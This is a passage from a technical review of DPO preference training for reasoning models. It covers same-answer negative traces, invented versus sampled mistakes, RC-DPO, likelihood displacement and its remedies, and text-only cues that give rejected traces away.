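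With the same kind of chosen trace, forced negatives did better by 0.6 or 0.7 points on MathVista, and by 2.7 and 0.7 points on M3CoT. Sampling error on one of these scores is at least a point, so only the 2.7-point difference stands out. Tan and colleagues attribute the gains to the number of mistakes, arguing that more factual errors make a better negative. People who build negatives by inserting a single small error assume nearly the opposite. This experiment doesn't settle which view is right, because it didn't control the number of errors.

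In the last row, training on pairs that consisted only of a right and a wrong option, with no reasoning, cut accuracy on M3CoT by almost 16 points. A preference between answers alone evidently doesn't teach this model to reason.

### Small changes to the text

Two methods from 2024 make negatives by changing a few words or digits in a correct trace. *Enhancing Semantics in Multimodal Chain of Thought via Soft Negative Sampling* edits explanations so that they read almost like the original but differ in meaning. Its model writes an explanation first and answers in a separate stage, so the edited text contains no final answer, and whether the answer would stay the same depends on the second stage. The training also uses a contrastive loss instead of DPO.

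*PORT* applies preference training to text-only reasoning and creates negatives by corrupting digits. It reports a relative gain of 7.77% on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K and no gain on the school science questions in ARC. For a model that starts at 60%, the GSM8K gain would be about 4.7 percentage points.

Changing digits in a trace doesn't guarantee that the final answer stays the same. Take the trace "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17, so the answer is 17". If the first 12 becomes 13, the trace has a false step but still ends in 17. If the last 17 becomes 19, every step is true and only the answer is wrong. Making same-answer negatives this way requires leaving the answer's digits unchanged and, as with any other edit, checking the result.

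### Invented and sampled mistakes compared

Sampling mistakes and writing them are both practical, so the choice depends on which gives better negatives. The most detailed comparison is in *Long Listening Thoughts*, for which Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about audio recordings. They decided against using mistakes sampled from that model as their main source of negatives because it didn't reliably write out its reasoning, and its errors lacked variety and might not suit other models.

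A language model invents the mistakes. Given the question, a correct trace and a detailed text description of the recording, it has to write a plausible trace in which something is misheard or overlooked and the final answer is wrong. In one example, the question is which instrument provides the rhythm, and the correct answer is drums. In the invented trace, heavy compression masks the drums and a violin drives the groove.

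Another language model then continues some of these traces after a cue such as "Let me listen again", and a checker keeps only the continuations that reach the right answer. The team built 20,000 pairs of each of these types:

| Pair type | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short contrast | Correct trace | Wrong trace |
| Refine contrast | Correct trace with further checking | Wrong trace |
| Correction contrast | Wrong trace followed by its correction | Wrong trace alone |

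In every pair, the chosen response ends in the right answer and the rejected one in a wrong answer. The correction pairs hold something else fixed, namely the opening. Let r be the wrong reasoning that both responses share, k its correction, and s the ending that commits to the wrong answer. Then

$$\log \pi_\theta(r,k \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(r,s \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(k \mid x,r) - \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x,r)$$

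The probability of r cancels for both the trained model and the reference model, so DPO gets no signal from these pairs about whether to make the mistake, only about what to do after making it.

When the team replaced the correction pairs with more of the other two types, accuracy fell on two audio-understanding benchmarks, from 63.7% to 62.2% on MMAR and from 66.0% to 64.4% on MMSU. It hardly changed on a third, MMAU Test-mini. All results in the paper come from single runs.

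To compare sources, the team also collected wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and repeated the training with those.

| Training | Source of mistakes | MMAU Test-mini | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 50,000 questions | Sampled | 72.9 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuning on 50,000 questions | Invented | 74.6 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, then DPO | Sampled | 77.9 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
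| Full fine-tuning, then DPO | Invented | 78.2 | 63.7 | 66.0 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that invented mistakes generally work better. For DPO, however, the differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.2 points, effectively a tie. The clear advantage of inventing mistakes is quantity. From 50,000 questions, inventing mistakes produced 31,400 usable traces with a mistake and a correction, while one round of sampling produced 4,100. A second round added 4,300, but 1,800 of those were for questions the first round had already covered.

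The quality of the invented mistakes is harder to judge. Annotators checked 48 of them and rated 77% as believable mishearings, but the two people who judged each one agreed 66% of the time, barely more than by chance.

### Whether negatives need to be on-policy

Work on hallucination makes the tie surprising. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), Yang, Luo and colleagues argue that results depend largely on whether the training pairs are on-policy for the reference model. In their account, DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model hinders learning from responses that model would hardly ever write. If so, invented mistakes should be at a disadvantage.

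Likelihood measurements in *Long Listening Thoughts* suggest why they weren't. The paper calculates the average negative log-probability per token of a text, which is lower when the model assigns it a higher probability.

| Text | Original model | After fine-tuning, at the start of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct short trace | 2.173 | 0.715 |
| Invented mistake | 2.510 | 1.948 |
| Sampled mistake | 0.767 | 1.615 |

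For the original model, a typical token has a probability of about 46% in a sampled mistake and 8% in an invented one. After fine-tuning, these probabilities are 20% and 14%. The invented mistakes have the same length and format as the correct traces, so learning to write correct traces makes them more likely too. The same training moves the model away from its old style, which makes its own earlier mistakes less likely.

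So neither set was strictly on-policy when DPO began. The sampled mistakes came from the model before fine-tuning, and a fairer test would sample again from the fine-tuned model, as LLaVA-Reasoner did. The remaining gap of 0.333 per token isn't negligible either. Over a 100-token trace it adds up to about 33, which makes an invented trace about e³³ times less probable than a sampled one of the same length.

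The two findings can both be right. Yang, Luo and colleagues also start from corrected responses that the model didn't write, and bring them on-policy before using them in DPO. Fine-tuning on correct traces in the same format may bring invented mistakes partly on-policy too. But *Long Listening Thoughts* measures accuracy on audio questions, not how often a model describes things that aren't there, and on-policy data could matter more for the latter.

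This suggests that style matters as well as authorship for same-answer negatives. An edited trace that keeps most of the model's own wording should still be fairly likely under the reference model, but a trace that GPT-4.1 wrote from scratch may not be, unless the model has first learned to write in GPT-4.1's style.

### Why wrong traces hurt in fine-tuning

Before using DPO, Kim and colleagues tried adding the corrected mistakes to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate every example. With the full dataset, accuracy fell slightly, from 76.3% to 75.8% on MMAU Test-mini, from 62.2% to 61.4% on MMAR and from 65.0% to 64.1% on MMSU. It also fell on all three benchmarks in a smaller trial.

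Their explanation is that the model has trouble telling the wrong part of such a trace from the right part. Fine-tuning raises the probability of everything in the example. If the text is "There are four red cups. Wait, one of them is a shadow, so there are three", the model learns to write the correction, but also to start with four. In DPO, the rejected side contains the wrong trace without the correction, so the loss can lower the probability of stopping at four.

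After fine-tuning without the wrong traces, DPO raised the three scores by 1.9, 1.5 and 1.0 points. In 1,132 responses with a cue such as "Wait", the trained model changed a wrong answer to a right one 99 times and a right answer to a wrong one 56 times.

To keep training stable, the team added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss, with a weight of 1. In a correction pair, the chosen response starts with the wrong trace, so the model was still trained to imitate some wrong openings during DPO. There were 20,000 of these, compared with about 441,000 corrected mistakes in the full dataset. The better result may therefore come partly from the smaller number of wrong openings and not only from the difference in method. Repeating the DPO stage without the extra loss would help to separate the two explanations.

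Same-answer negatives avoid this problem as long as the false step appears only on the rejected side.

### Varying only the answer

None of these studies isolates the effect of whether the rejected trace has the right answer. SMART varies how the model reaches a wrong answer, *Long Listening Thoughts* varies who makes the mistake, and the two methods with self-scored reasoning mix right and wrong answers without separating their effects.

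One experiment in *Long Listening Thoughts* keeps the correct answer fixed but doesn't corrupt any reasoning steps. The team added 20,000 pairs in which the chosen response was a short correct trace and the rejected one was the same trace with further checking. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on MMAR and 1.0 on MMSU, and rose by 0.2 on MMAU Test-mini. When people compared such traces, they preferred the longer one 65% of the time, although two annotators agreed on only half of the cases. The pairs may therefore have taught the model to avoid the better response, which suggests that the rejected trace needs an actual flaw even when the answers match.

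The missing experiment would be simple to run on counting questions like the one about the cups. One rejected trace counts four red cups and answers yes, and another counts two and answers no. Both counts are off by one, and each answer follows from its count. A builder could train one model on pairs with the first kind of rejected trace and another on pairs with the second, using the same chosen traces, and compare how accurately the models count.

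The table compares the sources by what happens to the final answer of the rejected trace.

| Source | Who writes the rejected trace | Final answer | What the pair can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Reasoner | The model in training | Always wrong | To avoid steps that tend to lead to wrong answers |
| Structured Preference Optimization | The model in training | Free; one kind repeats the chosen action, right or wrong | To prefer reasoning that the model rates highly |
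| PSO | The model in training, with past failures in its prompt | Free; can be right | To prefer right answers and reasoning that the model rates highly |
| SMART | The model in training, told a wrong option | Forced wrong | To reject arguments for wrong options |
| Soft negative sampling | A text edit | None in the edited text | To tell apart explanations with similar wording |
| Digit corruption | A text edit | Free, unless the builder protects it | To avoid false numbers |
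| *Long Listening Thoughts* | A separate language model | Forced wrong | To avoid a mistake, or to correct it after making it |

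## What the preference loss learns when both answers are the same

DPO scores each response as a whole, but a response has two parts. The model writes the trace first and then answers with the trace in front of it, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(c, a \mid x) = \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)$$

Let c⁺ be the sound trace, c⁻ the corrupted one and a the answer they share. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(β(T + A)), where

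$$\begin{aligned}
T &= \log\frac{\pi_\theta(c^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(c^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c^-\mid x)}\\
A &= \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x,c^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x,c^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x,c^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x,c^-)}
\end{aligned}$$

The trace term T grows as the model becomes more likely to write the sound trace and less likely to write the corrupted one. The answer term A grows as the answer becomes more likely after the sound trace and less likely after the corrupted one.

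If the two answers differed, the model could raise A just by learning which answer is right. When both answers are "yes", making "yes" more probable after both traces doesn't help, because the increase after the corrupted trace is subtracted from the increase after the correct one. A can rise only if the model changes how strongly each trace supports the answer.

The loss depends only on the sum of T and A, so training can lower it by changing either term, and nothing in the pair determines which.

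### RC-DPO: the same answer after two different traces

*Reasoning Matters* presents evidence that DPO on whole responses mostly trains the answer. The team used OPA-DPO, the on-policy method of Yang, Luo and colleagues, and tracked the gap between chosen and rejected responses separately for the trace and the answer. The gap grew faster for the answer during training. The team then built the reverse of same-answer pairs, with the same correct trace on both sides and different answers. A model trained on these pairs invented objects in its captions about as often as one trained on the full responses.

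This is suggestive, but similar scores don't prove that the two models learned the same thing. The task was to describe an image, so the "answer" was a paragraph that largely repeated the trace, and training on one could easily carry over to the other. The overlap also makes it harder to interpret the paper's finding that answers contained no invented objects when the trace had none. The answer may have depended on the trace, or the same misperception may have shaped both.

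The team's remedy, Reasoning-Conditioned DPO (RC-DPO), keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds a second loss that contains only the answer term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RC}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RC}} = -\log\sigma(\beta A)$$

Both β and the weight λ are 0.1. The training data comes from the model itself, in three stages:

1. The team fine-tunes the model on 10,000 examples so that it writes numbered steps followed by an answer.
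2. For each of 5,000 further questions, a tree search explores up to three continuations per step over 30 rounds. Qwen3-VL scores the completed responses, and the best one supplies the sound trace c⁺ and the answer a.
3. The model writes another response to the same question. The team measures how much attention each word of its trace pays to the image and deletes the top 20%. What remains is c⁻.

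Deleting words damages the text rather than introducing a false claim, such as a wrong count. For example, "There are three red cups and two blue cups" might become "There are red and two blue cups". The damaged text may no longer support the answer, but a VLM seldom writes such text on its own.

The corrupted trace also isn't derived from the sound one. It comes from a separate response with its own answer, which the ordinary DPO loss uses on the rejected side. Only the added loss holds the answer fixed, by placing a after c⁻. Since a is a paragraph written to follow c⁺, it will often mention things that were missing from c⁻ even before the deletions. A therefore probably measures, in part, how well a matches the text of the trace before it.

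The selection of sound reasoning traces is less strict than the paper's description. According to the paper, Qwen3-VL judges visual consistency, logic and whether the answer is correct, but the printed prompt instructs it to look only for hallucinations and give a score of 0, 1 or 2, and includes no answer key.

The main test was Object HalBench, in which models caption 300 photographs. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention at least one object missing from the image's annotations.

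| Model | Before training | OPA-DPO | RC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7 | 30.3 | 18.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | 31.7 | 27.0 | 24.3 |

RC-DPO did best on all four models. Sampling error on one of these scores is around 2.5 points, so its lead over OPA-DPO on OpenVLThinker could be due to chance. The differences on R1-Onevision and ThinkLite-VL are far too large to be due to chance.

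Some of the improvement comes from captions that mention fewer objects. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, the share of annotated objects covered by the captions fell from 63.7% to 59.5% for R1-Onevision and from 59.3% to 56.2% for MM-Eureka. On Object HalBench, fewer of MM-Eureka's captions contained an invented object after RC-DPO than after OPA-DPO, but 5.4% of the objects mentioned were invented in both cases.

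Results on questions with short answers were more modest. In POPE, the model must say whether a given object is in the image. R1-Onevision's accuracy on the easiest version rose from 76.8% to 87.3%, but OPA-DPO had already reached 85.5%. On the hardest version, OPA-DPO was slightly ahead for two of the four models. On the MathVista portion of VMCBench, the closest of these to a reasoning test, MM-Eureka's score rose from 73.3% to 74.3%.

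In the ablations, removing any one of the added loss, the tree search or the deletions increased the number of captions with invented objects, and removing the added loss did the most harm. This is the best evidence that fixing the answer helps, because the tables don't include the model after fine-tuning alone, and fine-tuning also changes the output format. Deleting 20% of the words worked better than deleting more or fewer, and setting the weight λ above 0.1 made the results worse.

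RC-DPO therefore shows that a loss of this form can reduce invented objects in captions, but not what the loss does with a fluent trace that contains one false step.

### Which probability moves

A small calculation shows what the answer term rewards. Suppose the answer is the single word "yes". Before training, the model gives it a probability of 0.95 after the sound trace and 0.90 after the corrupted one. After training, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.60. Then

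$$A = \log\frac{0.97}{0.95} - \log\frac{0.60}{0.90} \approx 0.021 + 0.405 = 0.426$$

With β = 0.1, the margin βA is about 0.043, and the added loss falls from 0.693 to 0.672. About 95% of the margin comes from the drop after the corrupted trace. Without that drop, the loss would be 0.692.

This imbalance arises because the probability after the sound trace can't exceed 1, while the probability after the corrupted trace can keep falling toward 0. Raising the first from 0.95 to 1 would add only log(1/0.95), or 0.051, to A, but lowering the second can increase A without limit.

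The pressure also shifts during training. A language model gives each word a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If a word has probability p, a small increase in its score raises its log-probability by 1 − p times that increase. For "yes", this factor starts at 0.05 after the sound trace and 0.10 after the corrupted one, and ends at 0.03 and 0.40. The less likely "yes" becomes after the corrupted trace, the more easily training can lower its log-probability further.

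When a model is already confident, the answer term mainly teaches it not to give the correct answer after the corrupted trace. The loss doesn't control where the lost probability goes. It could go to "no" or to "wait, let me count again".

### The lesson depends on the kind of error

The value of that lesson depends on how the answer stayed the same despite the error. The table applies the two terms to the three kinds of error in the cups example.

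| Rejected response | What the trace term teaches | What the answer term teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Broken link: "one red cup, two blue cups, so yes" | Don't count one red cup | Don't answer yes after counts that imply no |
| Irrelevant error: "a glass table, three red cups, two blue cups, so yes" | Don't call the table glass | Be less sure of yes because of the table |
| Absorbed error: "four red cups, two blue cups, so yes" | Don't count four red cups | Don't conclude yes from four and two |

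The trace term is reasonable in every row, but the answer term suits only the broken link, where the stated counts don't support the answer. Even there, training the answer to follow the steps could lower accuracy until the steps improve. A model that miscounts the cups can still answer correctly, but it gets the question wrong if its answer follows the miscount.

When the error is irrelevant to the answer, "yes" should be equally probable after both traces. The loss penalises the model for assigning it equal probability, so the answer term is noise.

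The absorbed error is the worst case. Four is more than two, so the inference is valid and only its premise is false, yet the answer term lowers the probability of the valid conclusion. The model still has the photo as input, so it might learn to lower its confidence in an answer whenever the trace contradicts the photo. That would be useful in general, but here "yes" is correct for both the photo and the stated counts, so there is no good reason to withhold it.

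Ordinary DPO on complete responses also includes the answer term, so it has the same problem as RC-DPO. A builder can keep only the trace term by removing the answer from both responses before computing the loss. LLaVA-Reasoner's 90-token limit may have done this for many of its pairs.

### Why the sound trace can lose probability too

The trace term has its own problem, likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as training lowers the loss. The paper calls it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as "3 red cups" in place of "three red cups", and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

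Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace the effect to the gradients. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, meaning the direction in which a change of parameters raises it fastest, and let g⁻ be the same for the rejected response. After one small training step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\begin{aligned}
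\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) &\approx C\left(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\right)\\
\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) &\approx C\left(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \lVert g^-\rVert^2\right)
\end{aligned}$$

where C is a positive number that depends on the step size, β and the current loss. The inner product ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is large when the same change of parameters would raise both responses. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting link between the two probabilities gradient entanglement.

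Suppose ‖g⁺‖² is 4, ‖g⁻‖² is 9 and the inner product is 5. The chosen log-probability then changes by −C and the rejected one by −4C. The gap between them grows by 3C, which lowers the loss, but the model becomes less likely to write the sound trace. The chosen log-probability falls whenever the inner product exceeds ‖g⁺‖². Yuan and colleagues observe that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which makes the two log-probabilities more likely to fall together than to rise together.

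Edited pairs invite exactly this. One of the paper's theorems covers two responses that differ in a single word somewhere in the middle. After one DPO step, the chosen response changes as follows:

- Words before the edit keep the same probability.
- The edited word becomes more probable.
- Every word after the edit becomes less probable.

The drop occurs because the loss raises the probability of each later word after "three" and lowers the probability of the same word after "four". The contexts are nearly identical, so both updates act on almost the same parameters. The theorem assumes that the later words are at least as probable after the true statement as after the false one. The gradient is larger where a word is less probable, so the decrease outweighs the increase.

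If a later word has probability 0.9 after "three" and 0.8 after "four", and there is only one alternative to it, its log-probability in the chosen trace falls by 0.02 in the theorem's units. The edited word can gain at most 2 in these units, so if more than 100 such words follow the edit, the chosen trace as a whole must become less probable.

This is especially awkward for same-answer negatives, because at least the shared answer always follows the error. A wrong-answer edit can be confined to the last word, with no shared text after it. The worst case is an early mistake in a long trace with all the later text preserved.

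Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using pairs of responses that labelled the mood of a tweet. When each response was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative", training made the chosen response more probable. When both responses continued with "sentiment", the chosen response's probability fell, and it fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the differing words pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical.

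The test confirms the pattern but not the exact condition. In the longer cases, the measured inner products were too small to predict a fall in the probability of the chosen responses, but that probability fell anyway. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the one-step approximation is too rough.

### How similar is too similar?

Razin and colleagues found that training can make the preferred response less likely even when the two responses don't share an ending. They trained three language models on one prompt at a time, using single-token responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and harmless variants such as "yes" gained most of what it lost. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

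Yuan and colleagues prove that the probability of the chosen response rises in the single-token case. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' result because the theorem assumes that only the model's last layer is trained and that the plausible tokens start with equal probabilities. Razin and colleagues trained real models, and their theory also allows the internal representations to change.

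That theory leads to a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. To test this, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a general preference dataset by score, trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and measured how the probability of the chosen responses changed. The groups' order by displacement matched their order by score exactly. Ranking the pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, and the chosen responses became more probable in almost every group.

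That seems to contradict earlier work. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) summarises the Smaug project, which reported worse accuracy after DPO on pairs with small edit distances. The discrepancy is probably due to the data, since even the closest pairs in a general dataset tend to be two separately written responses, while an edited trace may differ from the original in one word.

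The CHES formula also implies a risk for edited traces. If H⁺ and H⁻ have the same norm, the score is at most zero, and equals zero only when the two vectors are identical. Near-copies of similar length therefore score close to that maximum. A rejected response that is much longer than the chosen one can score even higher.

The closest parallel to same-answer pairs in this work comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per unsafe prompt from a model that already refused most of them, and labeled refusals as preferred over compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so another model picked the better one. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Pairs with two refusals had high CHES scores, and training only on pairs of the same type also lowered the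 refusal rate.

Training the models to prefer one refusal over another thus made refusals rarer. By analogy, training a model to prefer one route to "yes" over another could make "yes" rarer, even though both responses in every pair contain it. The analogy isn't exact, because the refusals contained no false step and the models were text-only. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which DPO lowered performance on mathematics and reasoning, and notes that displacement is riskier in tasks where only a few responses are correct.

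*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the main measurement for VLMs. It trained InternVL3 models on about 320,000 private preference pairs and tracked each response's implicit reward, which is β times its log-ratio to the reference model. Under DPO, the chosen reward rose, then declined to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. The 14-billion-parameter model's POPE score dropped from 88.48 to 86.89.

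Under DPO, the chosen responses became more probable early on and then lost much of that gain, but their reward was still positive, which means they remained more probable than under the reference model. The result therefore doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition of likelihood displacement, although Huang and colleagues describe it that way. The pairs also mixed captions, multiple-choice answers, text recognition and formatting, so they don't show how severe the effect is for edited traces.

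### Remedies

Razin and colleagues got their best results by discarding similar pairs. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the refusal rate rose. This hardly helps with same-answer negatives, because those pairs are similar by design. Rewriting the later steps in different words would make the pairs less similar, but it would also introduce differences unrelated to the error.

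A common remedy for displacement is to add −μ log π_θ(y⁺ | x) to the loss, with μ > 0, so that training also raises the chosen response's probability directly. In one step, this term raises the chosen log-probability in proportion to μ‖g⁺‖² and the rejected one in proportion to μ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩. Displacement occurs when ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is larger than ‖g⁺‖², so whenever the remedy is needed, the added term raises the rejected log-probability more than the chosen one.

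In the example with gradients of 4, 9 and 5, DPO with β = 0.1 initially changes the log-probabilities of the sound and corrupted traces by −0.05 and −0.20 times the step size. A weight of 0.02 changes these figures to +0.03 and −0.10, so the sound trace becomes more likely and the corrupted one less likely, as intended. A weight of 1 changes them to +3.95 and +4.80, so the corrupted trace gains more than the sound one. Real training averages over many pairs, but the calculation suggests that the weight needs to be chosen carefully when the traces are nearly identical.

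Smaug's version, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, applies its penalty only to pairs whose chosen response is less probable under the model being trained than under the reference model. This limits the side effect to those pairs.

The evidence on likelihood terms is mixed. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the extra term prevented the drop in refusals but increased refusals less than filtering did. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tested the term on a general text dataset with LLaMA-3-8B, where it roughly halved two alignment scores relative to plain DPO, from 9.37 to 4.25 and from 16.77 to 8.45. The paper proposes a rival method, so there was less incentive to tune this one.

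*ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result, and in some of its pairs both traces reach the same answer. For text-only mathematics problems, the chosen trace is correct and short, and the rejected one is either wrong and longer, or correct but longer by at least five steps and 50% in tokens. With the extra term, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 54.8% to 58.3%, and its correct solutions became about a fifth shorter. Pan and colleagues also tried plain DPO and report that the version with the extra term shortens the reasoning while preserving its quality. But these pairs teach brevity, and their traces differ a good deal in length, unlike a pair whose traces differ only in one count.

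**Weakening the push on the rejected side.** *DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the rejected reward by a factor below 1, which reduces the downward pressure on text that both responses share. ACPO adjusts the factor during training:

$$\alpha = \frac{r(y^+) - \delta\,(|y^+| + |y^-|)}{r(y^-)}$$

Here, r is the implicit reward, |y| is the length in tokens, and δ is 0.1. The formula limits α to between 0 and 1, but the team used 0.3 to 0.95. For two traces of 100 tokens each, the target gap is 20. If the reward is 5 for the chosen trace and −25 for the rejected one, the gap is 30, so α falls to 0.6, which weakens the push on the rejected trace.

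With this change, the chosen reward settled near +10 instead of +2, and the larger model scored 89.22 on POPE. DPO-Shift, which uses a fixed factor, did almost as well on that model, with 89.00, but on the 8-billion-parameter model it scored 86.87 compared with ACPO's 89.32.

Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its length before subtracting. In the example, the chosen log-probability would then rise by 0.33 and the rejected one would fall by 0.5, in units of the step size. This method works for any pair whose gradients don't point in exactly the same direction, but it requires computing the two responses' gradients separately. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces DPO's measure of distance from the reference model.

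**Training only on the words that differ.** This remedy, also from Yuan and colleagues, fits edited traces best. Their version learns which words matter and ignores the rest, and they offer it as a design without testing it. For an edited trace, the builder already knows which word the editor changed. If h is the opening that both traces share, the loss only has to compare "three" and "four" after h:

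$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{three}\mid x,h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{three}\mid x,h)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{four}\mid x,h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{four}\mid x,h)}\right)$$

If training raises "three" from 0.80 to 0.90 and lowers "four" from 0.15 to 0.05, this loss falls from 0.693 to 0.634. The loss excludes the shared words after the edit, so they can't lower the probability of the sound trace. This removes at least one cause of falling probability, though Razin and colleagues' single-token results show that "three" could still become less likely.

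The builder should include only the first false word, not every word that differs. An editor who changes the count to four will also change the later comparison to "four is more than two", which is true and follows from the new count. Penalising that comparison would cause the same problem as the answer term.

Because the answers are identical, a loss restricted in this way also leaves out A. That is right for absorbed and irrelevant errors, where A would train the wrong behavior. For a broken link, the builder needs A and can add it back as a separate loss, as RC-DPO does. But A compares the same word after two similar contexts, which is the situation that causes displacement, so "yes" may also become less probable after the sound trace. This might be one reason larger weights hurt RC-DPO, although *Reasoning Matters* attributes the harm to interference with the rest of the preference training.

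None of these studies tested its remedy on fluent negatives that keep the same answer but contain a false step. Until one does, a builder can check for problems by logging three values on held-out pairs: the log-probability of the sound trace, that of the answer after the sound trace, and that of the answer after the corrupted trace. The training loss combines these values and can improve even while the first two fall.

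## What else can tell the two traces apart

DPO is meant to teach the VLM to avoid the false step, but the VLM can also lower the loss by using any other feature that appears more often in the rejected traces. If the editor tends to write "one can see four red cups" where the original model writes "there are three red cups", the VLM can learn to avoid "one can see" and go on miscounting. This does little harm in one pair, but if the phrase recurs across thousands of pairs, it predicts the label better than any particular error does, and the VLM can use it without the photo.

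### Marks that give a rejected trace away

In each row of the table, a simple rule separates the two traces without the photo.

| Mark | Chosen trace | Rejected trace | Rule the model could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor's wording | "There are three red cups" | "One can see four red cups" | Avoid "one can see" |
| Length | "Three red, two blue" | "Four red cups on the table, with two blue ones" | Write less |
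| Damaged grammar | "There are three red cups" | "There four red cups" | Avoid broken sentences |
| Contradiction in the text | "Three red and two blue, five in all" | "Four red and two blue, five in all" | Make the sums agree |
| Improbable claim | "Three red cups" | "Forty red cups" | Avoid unusual numbers |

Some of the methods described earlier can leave such marks. RC-DPO's deletions damage the grammar, and SceneAlign's unequal prompts can give the two traces different wording and detail. Even an edit that looks natural can show which trace was changed. If the editor always adds one to a count, choosing the trace with the smaller number gives the right answer every time.

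Damaged grammar and improbable claims have already made some tests of image understanding unreliable. Several benchmarks tested whether models such as CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image, could tell a true caption from a slightly altered one. The altered captions were often clumsy or nonsensical, so a model could reject them without the image. *SugarCrepe* (2023) showed that two text-only models, one scoring grammar and the other plausibility, beat CLIP on nearly all of these benchmarks.

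### Reward models that never saw the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how well reward models can pick the preferred response from text alone. They trained the models, which give each response a score, on three preference datasets of responses about images, using a loss with the same logistic form as DPO's. They removed the images either from testing only or from both training and testing. The table shows how often the model scored the chosen response higher on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

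| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

POVID is the closest of the three to an edited-trace dataset, because its rejected responses are correct answers with false details injected. A model that never saw an image still picked the chosen response 99.5% of the time. According to Li and colleagues, the injected text often describes things the question didn't ask about, and the model learned to score such descriptions lower. The reward model trained on POVID with images did no better, and its accuracy fell as low as 47.8% on pairs from another dataset, slightly worse than guessing.

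Length explains little of the text-only models' accuracy. The chosen response was the longer one in 31.5% of POVID pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, but balancing the test sets for length lowered the models' accuracy only slightly.

These datasets don't hold the final answer fixed, and many of their responses are descriptions rather than reasoning traces. A same-answer dataset with small edits could contain fewer cues that identify the corrupted trace. But keeping the answer fixed doesn't remove those cues by itself, and POVID shows how strong they can be when one process writes all the errors.

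### Changing the steps and the answer separately

A builder might ask a judge model whether each corrupted trace is worse than a sound one. The audit by Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, suggests that the judge's verdict would mostly depend on the answer. CoT-Pass@k is a measure of mathematical ability that counts a solution only if its answer is right and a judge approves its reasoning. The audit took 720 solutions with correct answers, from two small Qwen3.5 models, and made four altered copies of each using fixed rules instead of a language model:

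- **Changed number.** One number in the middle of the trace becomes a near miss, such as 48 for 47. It's never a number from the question or the answer.
- **Missing ending.** The last quarter of the reasoning disappears, but the correct answer stays.
- **Wrong answer only.** The final answer changes and the reasoning doesn't.
- **Wrong answer throughout.** The same wrong value replaces the correct answer wherever it occurs in the trace.

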